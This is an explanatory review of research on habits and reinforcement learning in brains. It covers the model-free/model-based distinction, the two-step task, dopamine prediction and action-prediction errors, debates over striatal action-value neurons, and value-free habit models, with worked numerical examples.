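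People whose earlier choices showed more planning were better at withholding responses for the worthless coin (p = 0.003). The strength of their model-free learning did not significantly predict how well they did this (p = 0.945). In a second experiment with 95 new people, those who planned more were again more sensitive to devaluation.

This supports half of the 2005 mapping. Model-based choice in one task goes with goal-directed choice in the other, as the theory predicts. General alertness might also help people do well in both, though the team did take account of how often each person had failed a test on the instructions. The results count against the other half of the mapping. If model-free values produce habits, people who learn more from them should find it harder to stop, but there was no sign of this.

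A defender of the theory could reply that 200 trials created no habits for the test to detect, since most attempts to create habits in the laboratory by overtraining people have failed. But people showed model-free learning in those same trials, so on this account that learning was not producing habits. The defender would have to say that cached values become habits only later, when they control behavior in place of planning, and the training studies give little support for that.

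### Players who misunderstand the game

The model-free pattern might not come from model-free learning. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare came to this idea by accident. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* recounts that they had designed a two-step task to study habits and found that winning sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice. Neither model-free nor model-based learning predicts this, and they concluded that people had misunderstood the game. They rewrote the instructions as a story that gave a physical reason for each event, including the rare transitions. In one version, players were musicians who travelled to two mountains and played the flute for genies in return for gold coins.

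The story was meant to reduce confusion about the task. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, reported that people given these fuller instructions made mostly model-based choices, with little or no model-free influence.

Misunderstanding can imitate model-free learning because a planner with the wrong model makes systematic mistakes. Suppose a player always plans, but thinks of rare transitions as glitches that are hardly worth learning from. This player uses a learning rate of 0.2 after common transitions and 0.05 after rare ones. With both colours at 0.5 and A as the last choice, the planned advantage of A over B becomes:

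| Previous round | Advantage of A |
|---|---|
| Common transition, win | +0.04 |
| Rare transition, win | −0.01 |
| Common transition, no win | −0.04 |
| Rare transition, no win | +0.01 |

A's advantage, averaged over the two kinds of transition, is +0.015 after a win and −0.015 after no win. The player is therefore more likely to repeat a choice that won, which is the usual sign of model-free learning. The player's choices also show the interaction between reward and transition type. An analyst would classify this player as a hybrid, although the player has never stored a value for A or B. Both averages would be zero if the learning rates were equal.

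Feher da Silva and Hare used simulations to show that such mistakes can make the standard analysis give wrong results, and found that misunderstandings of the task were common. In an earlier 2019 version of the paper, they concluded that a simple division between model-free and model-based learning cannot explain behaviour in this task, or the links others had drawn between reward learning, habits and compulsive behaviour.

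A preregistered replication only partly reproduced the result. It gave the same musician story to 59 students, where the original study had 24 participants. The students showed a mixture of the two patterns, and excluding those who failed questions about the rules made no meaningful difference. The same researchers tested another 59 students with each option always in the same place on the screen, so that each symbol went with the same movement. Winning had a larger effect in this group, which suggests that the model-free pattern is related to links between a stimulus and a movement. However, the difference was only just significant on a one-sided test, and the fitted weight on model-based values hardly changed.

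Confusion, then, probably explains some of the model-free behaviour in earlier experiments, but not necessarily all of it. People may also have had little reason to plan. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) notes that planning earned players little extra in the original version of the task.

Feher da Silva and Hare's group later challenged the brain evidence too. They identified flaws in the analyses that had found model-free and model-based prediction errors together in the ventral striatum. With better analyses, they found no evidence of model-free errors there. This finding goes further than the 2011 result, which was evidence only against a purely model-free signal. It also fits the animal experiments in which dopamine responses depended on knowledge of the task.

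The same work questioned why people would use cached values at all. Kool, Gershman and Cushman, in *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, describe the common view that people trade the accuracy of planning against the effort it takes. If so, people who plan more should work harder. But Feher da Silva and Hare's group found that instructions that led to more correct planning reduced mental effort. Players who understand the game may find planning easy. Researchers still use the older framework, however. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, concluded from another two-stage task that the demands of the environment guide how people divide control between the two strategies.

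### Habits as sequences of actions

Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, accept that people act habitually in the two-step task but explain this without cached values for single actions. They propose that practice joins actions into chunks that run from start to finish regardless of what happens in between. For example, deciding to eat at a restaurant across the road sets off a routine of walking to the crossing, looking left and stepping out. The goal-directed system chooses the routine, which then runs habitually. The driver who turns toward the old house could have made a single decision to drive home, which set off the old series of turns.

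In their version of the task, people pressed one of two keys to reach one of two slot machines, then pressed one of the same two keys to play it. Suppose someone presses left, then right, and wins. The goal-directed system learns that the left-right sequence wins and is more likely to choose it again, whether the transition was common or rare. This produces the effect of winning that others had attributed to cached values. When the person chooses single key presses instead, planning produces the interaction between winning and transition type.

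The two accounts differ when the next round leads to the other slot machine. A model-free learner has separate values for each machine, so a win on one doesn't make it more likely to press the same key on the other. Someone in the middle of a left-right sequence should press right even though the machine is different.

Fifteen people each played 270 rounds, and their choices matched the sequence account. After a win, people who repeated their first key press also tended to repeat the second, even on the other machine, but people who changed their first key press did not. The win therefore had not just made that second key more attractive everywhere. The repeated second presses were also faster than the others, as expected if people had already decided on them. Models with sequences fitted the choices better overall than models with a separate cached value for each step.

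The experiment was small, and Dezfouli and Balleine do not claim to have ruled out model-free learning. A cached-value system could operate alongside the sequences, although their data can be explained without one. They also had to change the original task to run this test. In the original, the symbols switched sides, so repeating a choice did not always mean repeating a movement, and a sequence would have to be made up of symbol choices.

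The account has more difficulty explaining devaluation in rats. If the goal-directed system chooses a sequence for what it leads to, a rat should stop pressing when the food at the end becomes worthless. Dezfouli and Balleine discuss two ways the choice could become insensitive to the outcome. The sequence might have grown longer, so that the outcome now falls in the middle of it and no longer affects the choice. Or the brain might store a cached value for the whole sequence, which would bring back model-free values, but for whole sequences instead of single actions.

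Balleine and Dezfouli later argued that habits and goal-directed control cooperate on each action. They proposed that a stimulus brings an action to mind, and the value of its outcome then determines whether the animal carries it out. In one experiment, rats alternated between two actions, the first earning one food and the second another. After the actions no longer earned food and the rats had stopped performing them, the experimenters delivered the first food without requiring an action. The rats responded with the second action, which had always followed that food, rather than the action that had earned it, even when the first food had been devalued. The food seems to have signaled what to do next. But in a related experiment, devaluing the food that an action earned made the rats perform it less vigorously. Their account would make it misleading to ask which of two controllers produced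 a given lever press.

### More than two ways to choose

Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, argue against placing all behaviour on a single scale from model-free to model-based. They accept that the two algorithms have been useful, especially for understanding dopamine, but they object that an algorithm is not the same thing as a mental process, and that many different processes can produce the same pattern of choices.

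Planning can fail in several ways. To respond to devaluation, a person has to update the goal, search the right model for a way to reach it, and act on the result. Someone who fails at any of these steps will look model-free if the analysis allows no other alternative to planning. This may partly explain why Gillan found a link with planning but none with model-free learning. It also makes Smittenaar's result harder to interpret, since disrupting the prefrontal cortex might have impaired planning without revealing a second system.

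A learner that doesn't plan can also look like one that does. A model-free learner can adapt quickly to a change if its states include enough information about the context. It could also store, for each state, how often it tends to visit other states afterwards (a *successor representation*). If one of those states then becomes worthless, the learner can adjust its values without searching through a sequence of steps. Other learners use a model without planning. For example, someone who sees the reward the rejected option would have given can update the cached values of both options, because they know how the two are related.

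Some strategies do not belong on the scale. A player in the two-step task could remember only the last round, then repeat a choice that won and change one that lost. This strategy leads to the same four predictions as for the model-free player above, but it requires neither a running estimate of reward nor a habit.

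## What the brain stores: action values, state values or only action tendencies

In the 2005 theory, the habit system stores a cached value for each action, as in Q-learning. If the brain works like an actor-critic, habits could instead consist of the actor's action tendencies, and the critic would hold the cached values. Q-learning, SARSA and actor-critic learning calculate different errors when an animal faces a choice, so recordings from dopamine neurons can help distinguish them.

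### What dopamine should signal at a choice

Suppose a monkey sees two pictures and picks one. Picture A brings juice 75% of the time and picture B 25% of the time. The juice is worth 1, γ is 1, and the pictures appear after an unpredictable wait with a value of 0. The monkey picks A on 75% of trials and B on the rest, a pattern known as probability matching. After long training, the error when the pictures appear is:

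| Algorithm | Value it assigns to the choice | Error if the monkey will pick A | Error if the monkey will pick B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best option | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| SARSA | The option the monkey will take | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Actor-critic | The average, 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Only the SARSA error depends on which option the monkey is about to choose, so the informative trials are those on which the monkey chooses the worse option.

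Morris, Nevet and colleagues (2006), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons encode decisions for future action*, recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys. On reference trials the monkeys followed an instruction, and on decision trials they chose between two options. The dopamine response on decision trials reflected the value of the option the monkey was about to take, as in SARSA, so the monkey had already made its choice when the neurons responded. Since dopamine neurons do not represent places or movements, Morris and colleagues concluded that the choice probably comes from elsewhere in the brain, and that dopamine influences later choices by changing connections in the striatum and related structures.

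A year later, Roesch, Calu and Schoenbaum got a different result in rats. An odour signalled whether the rat had to go to the left well, had to go to the right well, or could choose. The wells differed in how much liquid they gave or how soon they gave it. When the rat could choose, the response of its dopamine neurons at first reflected the value of the better option, even if the rat then took the worse one.

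This fits Q-learning, but an actor-critic would produce almost the same result. An animal that picked A on 95% of trials would have a state value of 0.725, close to the Q-learning figure of 0.75, and that value wouldn't depend on the coming choice either. The rat experiment is therefore better evidence against SARSA than for Q-learning.

The timing of the response may explain part of the disagreement. In *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards* (2016), monkeys chose by moving their eyes. Between 100 and 200 milliseconds after the options appeared, the dopamine response did not depend on which option the monkey would choose. Between 250 and 650 milliseconds, it was larger when the monkey chose the better option, and this difference emerged up to 130 milliseconds before the eyes moved. The same neurons' responses could resemble Q-learning early in a trial and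 SARSA later. But the monkeys in the 2006 experiment showed the effect of choice soon after the options appeared, so timing is probably not the whole explanation.

A late signal of this kind does not rule out an actor-critic either, because the critic's error can depend on the choice even though the system stores no action values. If settling on an option counts as a new state, worth 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, the critic produces a further error of 0.75 − 0.625 = +0.125 after settling on A and 0.25 − 0.625 = −0.375 after settling on B.

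In 2004, O'Doherty and colleagues looked for an actor and a critic in the human brain. Participants in a scanner either chose between pictures to earn juice or watched a computer choose. A critic should learn in both conditions, but an actor should learn only when the person is choosing. Activity in the ventral striatum tracked prediction errors in both conditions, while activity in the dorsal striatum did so mainly when people chose, as the actor-critic account predicts. However, a system that learned Q-values would also need errors mainly when there were actions to evaluate, so the scans suggest where the brain learns about actions but don't show what it stores.

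### Neurons that appear to store action values

Recordings from the striatum could provide more direct evidence of Q-values. In 2005, Samejima and colleagues had monkeys turn a handle left or right for a reward, and changed the chances of reward between blocks of trials. One direction might be rewarded 10% of the time in one block and 90% in another, while the other direction stayed at 50%. A neuron that stores the value of turning left should fire differently when the chance of reward for left changes, but not when only the chance for right changes. In more than a third of the striatal neurons they recorded, firing before the monkey moved varied with the value of just one direction.

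Many similar reports followed, but Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that none of them had established that striatal neurons represent action values. One problem is that learned values and the firing rates of many neurons both change slowly over many trials. Two slowly drifting quantities will often correlate by chance, and the usual statistical tests underestimate how often because they treat each trial as independent.

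To show how serious this is, they simulated neurons whose firing drifted randomly. The standard analysis classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, the same proportion as among simulated neurons that did follow an action value. It also classified 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as action-value neurons, although the values came from a simulated task unrelated to either recording. Adding more trials doesn't help, because weaker correlations then count as significant.

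Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed a stricter test, based on the idea that a real action-value neuron should follow the values from its own session better than those from sessions on other days. When they applied it to earlier recordings from the rat basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, the share of action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. The test misses some real action-value neurons, but it still detected 29% of simulated ones.

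The other problem remains even if the statistics are sound. A neuron that represents the policy, such as the probability of going left, will fire more as left gets better and less as right gets better. In noisy data, a researcher may detect only one of these correlations and conclude that the neuron stores the value of a single action. In a simulated learner that had no action values, the standard analysis misclassified 38% of the policy neurons as action-value neurons.

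Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, answered by reanalysing their own recordings, mostly from rats choosing between two arms of a maze. They first checked four strict tests on simulated neurons whose activity drifted about as much as that of the real ones, and each test gave false positives at the expected rate of about 5%. In the real data, action-value signals were weaker than in the original analyses but remained above chance in most of the brain areas they examined. They also argued that the 2018 test can be too strict, because blocks often follow similar patterns across sessions, so values from another day may resemble the correct ones.

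The exception was the dorsolateral striatum, where most tests did not detect action values. Overtrained rats need this region for their habits, and the 2005 theory placed cached action values there. The sample was small, at 123 neurons, but the tests found action values in the ventral striatum with only 68. The result does not rule out that the dorsolateral striatum stores action values, because the rewards changed often and these rats may not have been acting out of habit. The activity of its neurons did track the value of the chosen action around the time of the outcome.

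To address the confusion with policy, Shin and colleagues used the sum of the two action values as a stand-in for the value of the state and their difference as a stand-in for policy. A pure policy neuron should follow the difference and ignore the sum. Many of the action-value neurons followed the sum, so they could not all be policy neurons in disguise. But most of them carried a mixture of signals, and a mixture can itself look like an action value:

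(value of left + value of right) + (value of left − value of right) = 2 × value of left

A neuron that combines a critic's estimate of the situation's value with an actor's preference for choosing left could correlate with the value of choosing left, even if no part of the brain has learned that value separately.

*VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) recorded 5,109 neurons across the striatum in eight mice, and found that stimulating dopamine neurons was enough to make some of the striatal neurons follow action values. This is causal evidence that dopamine can create such signals. But the same difficulty applies here, because the action values came from a Q-learning model of the mice's choices, and neurons that encode only a preference between actions could also correlate with those values.

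### Learning a policy directly

Bennett, Niv and Langdon argued in 2021 that models which adjust a policy directly explain many findings more simply than models that first learn values. One of the simplest rules of this kind is called REINFORCE. In the version that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated, a single number W sets the preference for left over right, and a W of 0 means that each is equally likely. After each choice,

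change in W = α × (1 if rewarded, −1 if not) × (1 if left, 0 if right, minus the probability of left)

When α is 0.17, a rewarded left turn raises W from 0 to 0.17 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.085, and the probability of going left rises from 50% to about 52%. An unrewarded left turn would instead lower it to about 48%. W does not record how much reward to expect from either direction.

The actor in an actor-critic has the same limitation. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, imagine four actions that bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough learning, the actor's tendencies to choose them might have strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The actor then always takes the third action, which is one of the two best, but these strengths don't show that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

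Experiments that show people what they would have won from the other option can help test whether they learn values or only preferences. If both options win, a value learner should raise its estimate of both. A policy learner uses only which option did better, and strengthening its preference for one option weakens its preference for the other. Hayden and Niv describe a 2011 experiment by Li and Daw in which people's choices and striatal prediction-error signals suggested that they updated the two options in opposite directions.

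In a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned to choose between two options that sometimes won money, and separately between two that sometimes lost it. When the experimenters later paired the worse of the winning options with the better of the losing ones, people tended to choose the option that lost money. They had learned to prefer that option in its original pair, so a stored policy explains the mistake. But a learner that stored each option's value relative to the average of its pair could make the same mistake, so the result is stronger evidence against absolute values than against values in general.

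In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023), Coddington, Lindo and Dudman tested direct policy learning in thirsty mice. Sweetened water came a second after a tone ended, whatever the mouse did. With practice the mice collected the water sooner, partly by licking in advance and partly by reacting faster when it came. A policy-learning model fitted their behaviour better than a value-learning model with the same number of adjustable parameters.

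Coddington and colleagues built a model to explain this, in which the mouse learns from a performance error, meaning whether it collected the water faster or slower than expected. Dopamine in this model determines how much the mouse learns from the error, but not whether the error was good or bad. Dopamine would therefore resemble the learning rate α in the Q-learning rule rather than the prediction error δ.

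They tested this by roughly doubling the dopamine response to the water. Some mice got the extra dopamine only on trials when they had licked in advance, and others only on trials when they had not. The first group came to lick less in advance than the second. If dopamine signals that things went better than expected, the extra dopamine should have encouraged the first group to lick more in advance. The model predicts the observed result because a mouse that already licks in advance can seldom do better than expected but can easily do worse. Extra dopamine then makes it learn more from the trials that go worse than expected.

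Much stronger stimulation reversed the result. When mice received it on trials with advance licking, they licked more, as if dopamine signaled a positive prediction error. Coddington and colleagues point out that stimulation this strong is common in the field. Some of the experiments in which dopamine bursts acted as prediction errors may have used larger bursts than the brain normally produces. Their groups had only four to six mice each, and the task had no choice between actions. If the finding holds more widely, it casts doubt on the claims that the brain learns cached values from dopamine errors and that those values produce habits.

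It is less clear how the striatum could store a policy. Some of its neurons promote actions and others suppress them, and dopamine changes the connections of the two types in opposite ways. Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning*, showed that the usual account of these neurons fails. On that account, the drop in dopamine after a bad outcome would strengthen the neurons that had been suppressing the actions the animal did not take, making the bad action more likely. Learning works if the neurons that promote the chosen action and those that suppress it are both active once the animal has acted. Recordings from mice fit this prediction.

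The connections that support a policy may also need to change differently from those that support values. In *Distinct dopaminergic spike-timing-dependent plasticity rules are suited to different functional roles*, Sosis and Rubin (2025) simulated three rules for how dopamine changes connections. None worked well for learning both to estimate values and to choose actions, which suggests that different parts of the striatum follow different rules. An actor-critic would need such a division, but simulations cannot show that the brain has one.

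### Value as a common currency

Hayden and Niv also reject a broader idea from economics, that the brain gives every good a value on a single scale and chooses by comparing these values. Such a scale is often called a common currency, because it would let the brain compare unlike goods, such as juice and an hour's rest. This kind of value is the worth of a single outcome (r in the learning equations), not the expected total of future rewards.

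They argue that people can often choose without a single scale of value. Someone looking for a flat might compare rents first and consider the area only if the rents are similar. Simple rules like this explain many choices, including inconsistent ones that a single scale would not produce, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, fire in line with the value of what is on offer. But in the recordings that first revealed them, the response to one reward was weak when the alternative was better and strong when the alternative was worse. That looks more like a preference between two options than a separate value for each. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value on a common scale, they should respond the same way to two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice as to one picture that promises 0.2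 ml, even when the animal has never seen the two pictures together. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tested this.

In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) also deny that a universal scale underlies everyday choice, and suggest that people compare things only with respect to a particular goal or need. By contrast, the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada defended a "valuationist" model of the mind in 2025. De Font Reaulx summarises it as the view that minds contain simple representations of value that do not depend on concepts.

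*The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* (Sripada, 2026) replies to the critics by distinguishing several kinds of currency. One kind operates when a person decides and another when a person learns. A currency might also apply to the options themselves or at a higher level, as when psychological systems compete for control. Sripada also separates the claim that a mechanism in the brain uses values from the economist's claim that someone's choices can be described as if they maximised value.

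The distinction between deciding and learning matters most for habits. An actor can choose without using values, so it needs no common measure of reward to make a choice. But for juice and rest to train the same actor, something has to convert both into prediction errors of comparable size. Most of Hayden and Niv's evidence concerns decisions, and they accept that reinforcement learning presupposes some common measure of reward, though not one with all the properties economists expect.

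In *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, Fox and Loewenstein (2025) argue that even direct policy learning needs value. (Loewenstein had also questioned the action-value neurons in 2018.) Their argument is clearest when reward is delayed. Suppose again that pressing a lever lowers a chain, and pulling the chain brings a pellet. Pressing brings no immediate reward, so a rule that strengthened only immediately rewarded actions would never strengthen it. REINFORCE instead updates after the pellet arrives and credits the press with the discounted total reward that followed it, here 0.9 × 1. That total is a one-trial sample of the Q-value of pressing.

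In most laboratory tasks, reward follows a single choice, so the immediate reward equals the total reward. Fox and Loewenstein think this has made policy learning look more independent of value than it is. But they acknowledge that REINFORCE discards each sample of the total reward after learning from it and never uses it to choose actions. REINFORCE therefore has no cached values, but the learner has to remember everything it did until the reward arrives, whereas Q-learning can update after every step.

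### A policy trained by reward or by repetition

Even if the habit system stores only a policy, reward can still determine how its action tendencies change, as it does for the actor in an actor-critic model. The repetition rule instead strengthens an action each time it is taken, whether or not it is rewarded. Once a rat's critic fully predicts the pellet, another hundred rewarded presses leave the actor unchanged, whereas the repetition rule keeps strengthening the tendency to press. If the pellets stop, the next press weakens the actor's tendency, just as it would lower a Q-value, while the repetition rule strengthens the tendency again.

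The two can still be hard to tell apart. When two actions are equally rewarded, an actor may come to favour one through early luck, as in the juice example, and an observer could mistake this for the effect of repetition. The devaluation test does not separate them either, because making the food unpleasant in another cage changes neither kind of tendency. Experience of the action's new result does separate them. After one wrong turn toward the old house, the driver would be a little less likely to make it again if reward had trained the turn, and a little more likely if repetition had.

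## Habits formed by repetition, without values

In *Habits without Values* (preprint 2016, journal version 2019), Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig based a full theory of habit on the repetition rule. Thorndike had proposed a law of exercise alongside his law of effect, in which a link between a situation and a response grows stronger just through use. Miller and colleagues combined a rule like this with a separate goal-directed system, arguing against the 2005 theory that habits consist of cached values.

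### The habit rule in numbers

In the model, each action in each situation has a habit strength, H. After every choice, the strength of the action taken moves toward 1, and the strengths of the other actions move toward 0:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[taken − H(s,a)]

Here "taken" is 1 for the action the animal took and 0 for the others. The bracketed term is the *action prediction error*, the difference between "taken" and how strongly the habit system predicted that action. Suppose a rat has two levers, A and B, and α is 0.1.

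| Lever pressed | Pellet? | Error for that lever | H for A afterward | H for B afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A | No | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0 |
| B | Yes | 1 | 0.171 | 0.1 |
| A | No | 0.829 | 0.254 | 0.09 |

The last three columns do not depend on the pellets. If the rat keeps pressing A 80% of the time, the strengths will fluctuate around 0.8 and 0.2. Habit strength is therefore a running estimate of how often the animal takes each action, with more weight on recent choices.

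A habit system that learns only from repetition has no way of finding good actions. The goal-directed system finds them by estimating how much reward each action will bring. The habit system then learns from every action, whichever system chose it. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe behaviours as being "passed on" from the goal-directed system to the habit system in this way. A rat that presses A because it wants the food also builds up a tendency to press A even when it doesn't want the food.

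A third component, the arbiter, sets how much each system counts. Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, a doctoral thesis, gives the equations in a simplified form. Without two scaling constants, the drive toward an action is

drive = w × H + (1 − w) × Q

and actions with a higher drive are more likely. The weight on habit, w, rises when the habit strengths of the available actions are far apart. It falls when their values are far apart, because the choice then makes a real difference to reward.

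### Devaluation, free food and schedules

Suppose a rat can press a lever or rest. Pressing has always brought food, which was worth 1 until it made the rat ill, so the goal-directed system now values pressing at −1. The value and habit strength of resting are both 0. The weights below are invented and, for simplicity, don't change after the illness.

| Training | H for pressing | Weight on habit | Chance of pressing, food still good | Chance of pressing, food now bad |
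|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 presses | 0.41 | 0.2 | 71% | 33% |
| 50 presses | 0.995 | 0.7 | 73% | 60% |

After 50 presses, for example, the drive to press for the bad food is 0.7 × 0.995 + 0.3 × (−1), or about 0.40. The drive to rest is 0, so the rat usually presses. Devaluation lowers the chance of pressing by 38 percentage points after brief training but by only 13 after long training, and an experiment with few rats could easily miss the smaller drop.

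The 2005 theory explains devaluation about as well, but it explains contingency degradation less well. With enough free pellets, a Q-learner loses its preference for the lever. In the value-free model, the goal-directed system loses this preference too, but the habit strength of pressing remains high and w rises because the two actions no longer differ in value, so an overtrained rat keeps pressing. Collingwood notes that experiments have found this kind of resistance, and that Dezfouli and Balleine had already used it to argue against model-free accounts of habit. People have not shown it so far, even after three days of overtraining in a study by Molinero and colleagues.

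The arbiter also explains why interval schedules produce habits sooner than ratio schedules, which the 2005 simulations did not cover. Suppose a ratio schedule gives one pellet for every ten presses, and a rat spends half its time pressing 10 times a minute and half pressing 20 times. The slow rate earns one pellet a minute and the fast rate earns two. The arbiter measures how far these values typically lie from their average of 1.5, and here that distance is 0.5. If an interval schedule instead makes one pellet available each minute, both rates earn about one pellet a minute, and the distance is close to 0. The goal-directed system then barely favors either rate, so habit gains weight earlier. Dickinson gave a similar explanation in 1985.

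People and animals that choose repeatedly between the same options tend to repeat their last choice whether or not it was rewarded, as participants did in the two-step task. *Habits without values* treats this perseveration as another product of the habit system, so the same rule applies to both a bias that appears within minutes and a habit that takes weeks to form.

Habits of this kind should be slow to change. In one simulation, action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was, and after 1,000 trials their reward rates swapped. The goal-directed system soon preferred B, but the habit system kept favouring A until the simulated animal had chosen B fairly consistently. Shenhav described a practical consequence in The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019). On the value-free account, a person who learns that a habit's outcome has become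 worse also has to do something else often enough for it to replace the old action. If habits were values, learning this should be enough to change them.

### Where the cached values go

The theory is compatible with the brain having cached values. Miller and colleagues assign both model-free and model-based learning to the goal-directed system, because both choose actions by the reward they expect. They point out that brain signals for the two kinds of learning largely overlap, mainly in regions that researchers associate with goal-directed or Pavlovian behaviour rather than habit. Putting both in one system would explain why Daw and colleagues found their signals mixed in the ventral striatum. However, "goal-directed" is an awkward name for a cached value, as it is in Wagner's model of people under time pressure.

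In *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024) argue that conflicts between habits and goals have a simpler explanation, which needs no arbiter to decide which system is in charge. In their model, habits and goals both contribute to a single process that builds up support for each action over time.

Miller and colleagues supported their theory with computer simulations of results that were already known, and a model with this many adjustable parts can reproduce many results. Nebe and colleagues tested the theory's central claim with two new tasks that varied how often people made a response separately from how much it was worth. Responses that people had made more often became stronger habits, though this effect was only weakly related to the same people's performance on the devaluation tests.

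### Dopamine and movement in the tail of the striatum

If the brain follows the habit rule, something in it should signal the action prediction error. In 2020 Rafal Bogacz proposed that some dopamine neurons do this. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reported such a signal in mice.

A thirsty mouse started each trial by poking its nose into a central port, which set off a burst of overlapping tones. Water was available at a port on one side if most tones were low, and at a port on the other side if most were high. The team studied the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, which receives input from the auditory cortex. Mice that had lost this region before training learned more slowly and never became as accurate as other mice. Destroying only the dopamine neurons that project there had a similar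 effect, although mice without those neurons moved between the ports as quickly as usual.

The team used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the tail of the striatum and, for comparison, in the ventral striatum, where dopamine usually resembles a reward prediction error.

| Event | Dopamine in the ventral striatum | Dopamine in the tail |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse gets water, or gets none | Rises, or dips | Hardly changes |
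| The mouse turns toward the opposite side from the recording | Small response, the same for either side | Large response |
| The mouse learns the task | Response to the sound grows | Response to the movement shrinks |
| The mouse makes the same choice for the same sound as last time | Larger | Smaller |
| One port begins to give three times as much water | Response follows the change in value | No detectable change |

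The habit rule predicts this shrinking response, because the error falls from 1 toward 0 as a movement becomes the usual one for a sound. But mice also move differently as they improve, so a signal that only reflected movement might shrink too. The decline remained after the team accounted for speed and turning angle.

The researchers then tested whether the dopamine response depended on the movement itself or on how habitual it was after a given sound. Partway through a session with trained mice, they replaced the sound for one of the ports with white noise. The mice had to make the same movement for the same water. If a mouse's habit strength for turning left after the old sound were 0.9, turning left would produce an error of only 0.1. The white noise has no habit attached to it, so the same turn would now produce an error close to 1. In the six mice tested, dopamine in the tail rose when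 they made the familiar movement after the unfamiliar sound. In the ventral striatum, the response to the new sound was smaller than to the old one, as expected if the mice had not yet learned that it predicted water. The white noise alone did not raise dopamine in the tail when mice heard it while exploring an open arena.

The team excluded eight more mice from the analysis because their recordings, which were meant to come from the tail, showed responses to reward. Excluding animals that contradict a theory would normally be a serious problem, but the team examined the brains of six of the eight and found that the recording fibre had missed the tail in all six.

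### A signal that trains without rewarding

To test whether this dopamine causes learning, Greenstreet and colleagues used a laser to release extra dopamine in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain. They did this at the central port, when the sound called for a turn toward the opposite side. Over the session, the mice became biased toward that opposite side. The laser had no effect on the choice on the same trial, so it was not directly triggering the turns. Extra dopamine at the moment of the outcome produced no bias, and neither did extra dopamine in the ventral striatum at the moment of choice.

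The stimulation did not seem to be rewarding either. When mice could choose freely between ports, dopamine stimulation in the ventral striatum drew them to the port where they received it, but stimulation in the tail did not. Mice also neither sought nor avoided a place where they received tail stimulation. A gain in value could explain why Steinberg's rats went back to the port, but it explains the bias in these mice poorly, because tail stimulation did not make a port or a place attractive.

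Natural variation in dopamine supported the same conclusion. After a trial with a larger dopamine response in the tail, mice were more likely to repeat their choice, though this result came from only four mice. They also took a more similar path to the port.

### Two controllers and a transfer of control

Repetition alone could not have taught the mice the task. An untrained mouse that hears high tones goes left and right about equally often, so both habit strengths move toward 0.5. If chance favoured one side, repetition would strengthen that choice whether it was correct or not.

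Greenstreet and colleagues therefore built a model with two controllers. One is an actor-critic system that learns from reward prediction errors. The other stores links between sounds and movements, and learns from action prediction errors. On each trial, the model adds the two controllers' support for each movement, plus random noise, and selects the movement with the highest total.

Once the actor has learned enough to choose correctly on, say, 70% of trials, repetition also favours the correct movement. The habit strength of the correct movement moves toward 0.7 and that of the wrong movement toward 0.3, which makes the next choice more likely to be correct. In the simulations, the value-free controller never learned the task by itself. The actor-critic system could learn it alone, but learned faster with the value-free controller. This advantage appeared only after some initial learning,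 which matches the stage at which mice without the tail of the striatum fell behind the others.

The model also predicts that the tail should matter more as training goes on. To test this, the team briefly silenced neurons in the tail at different stages of training. Early on, this had no significant effect on the mice's choices. The effect began to increase consistently once the mice were choosing correctly on more than 65% of trials, and it was largest in experts. Expert mice also performed worse when a drug inactivated the tail on both sides. They did not perform worse when the drug inactivated the dorsomedial striatum, which rats need for goal-directed behavior, but this was tested in only three mice.

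In the value-free model of 2016, an arbiter shifts control to the habit system by changing the weights. Greenstreet's model has no arbiter. The actor's learned tendencies fade when reward prediction errors are small, which leaves the value-free controller controlling behavior. The team based this fading on other research into the striatum and did not demonstrate it in their own mice. Their experiments show that the tail of the striatum becomes important but provide less evidence about what happens to the actor.

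If the model is right, an expert mouse still has a cached value for each sound, because the critic keeps its predictions of reward, but that value no longer helps make the mouse turn left or right. The brain would therefore learn cached values, but those values would not produce habits.

### Whether the tail stores habits

These experiments did not include a devaluation test, which would have given the trained mice all the water they wanted and then checked whether they still responded to the tones, and whether silencing the tail made them stop. The dopamine signal does not depend on value, but the experiments did not test whether the resulting behaviour meets the usual definition of a habit.

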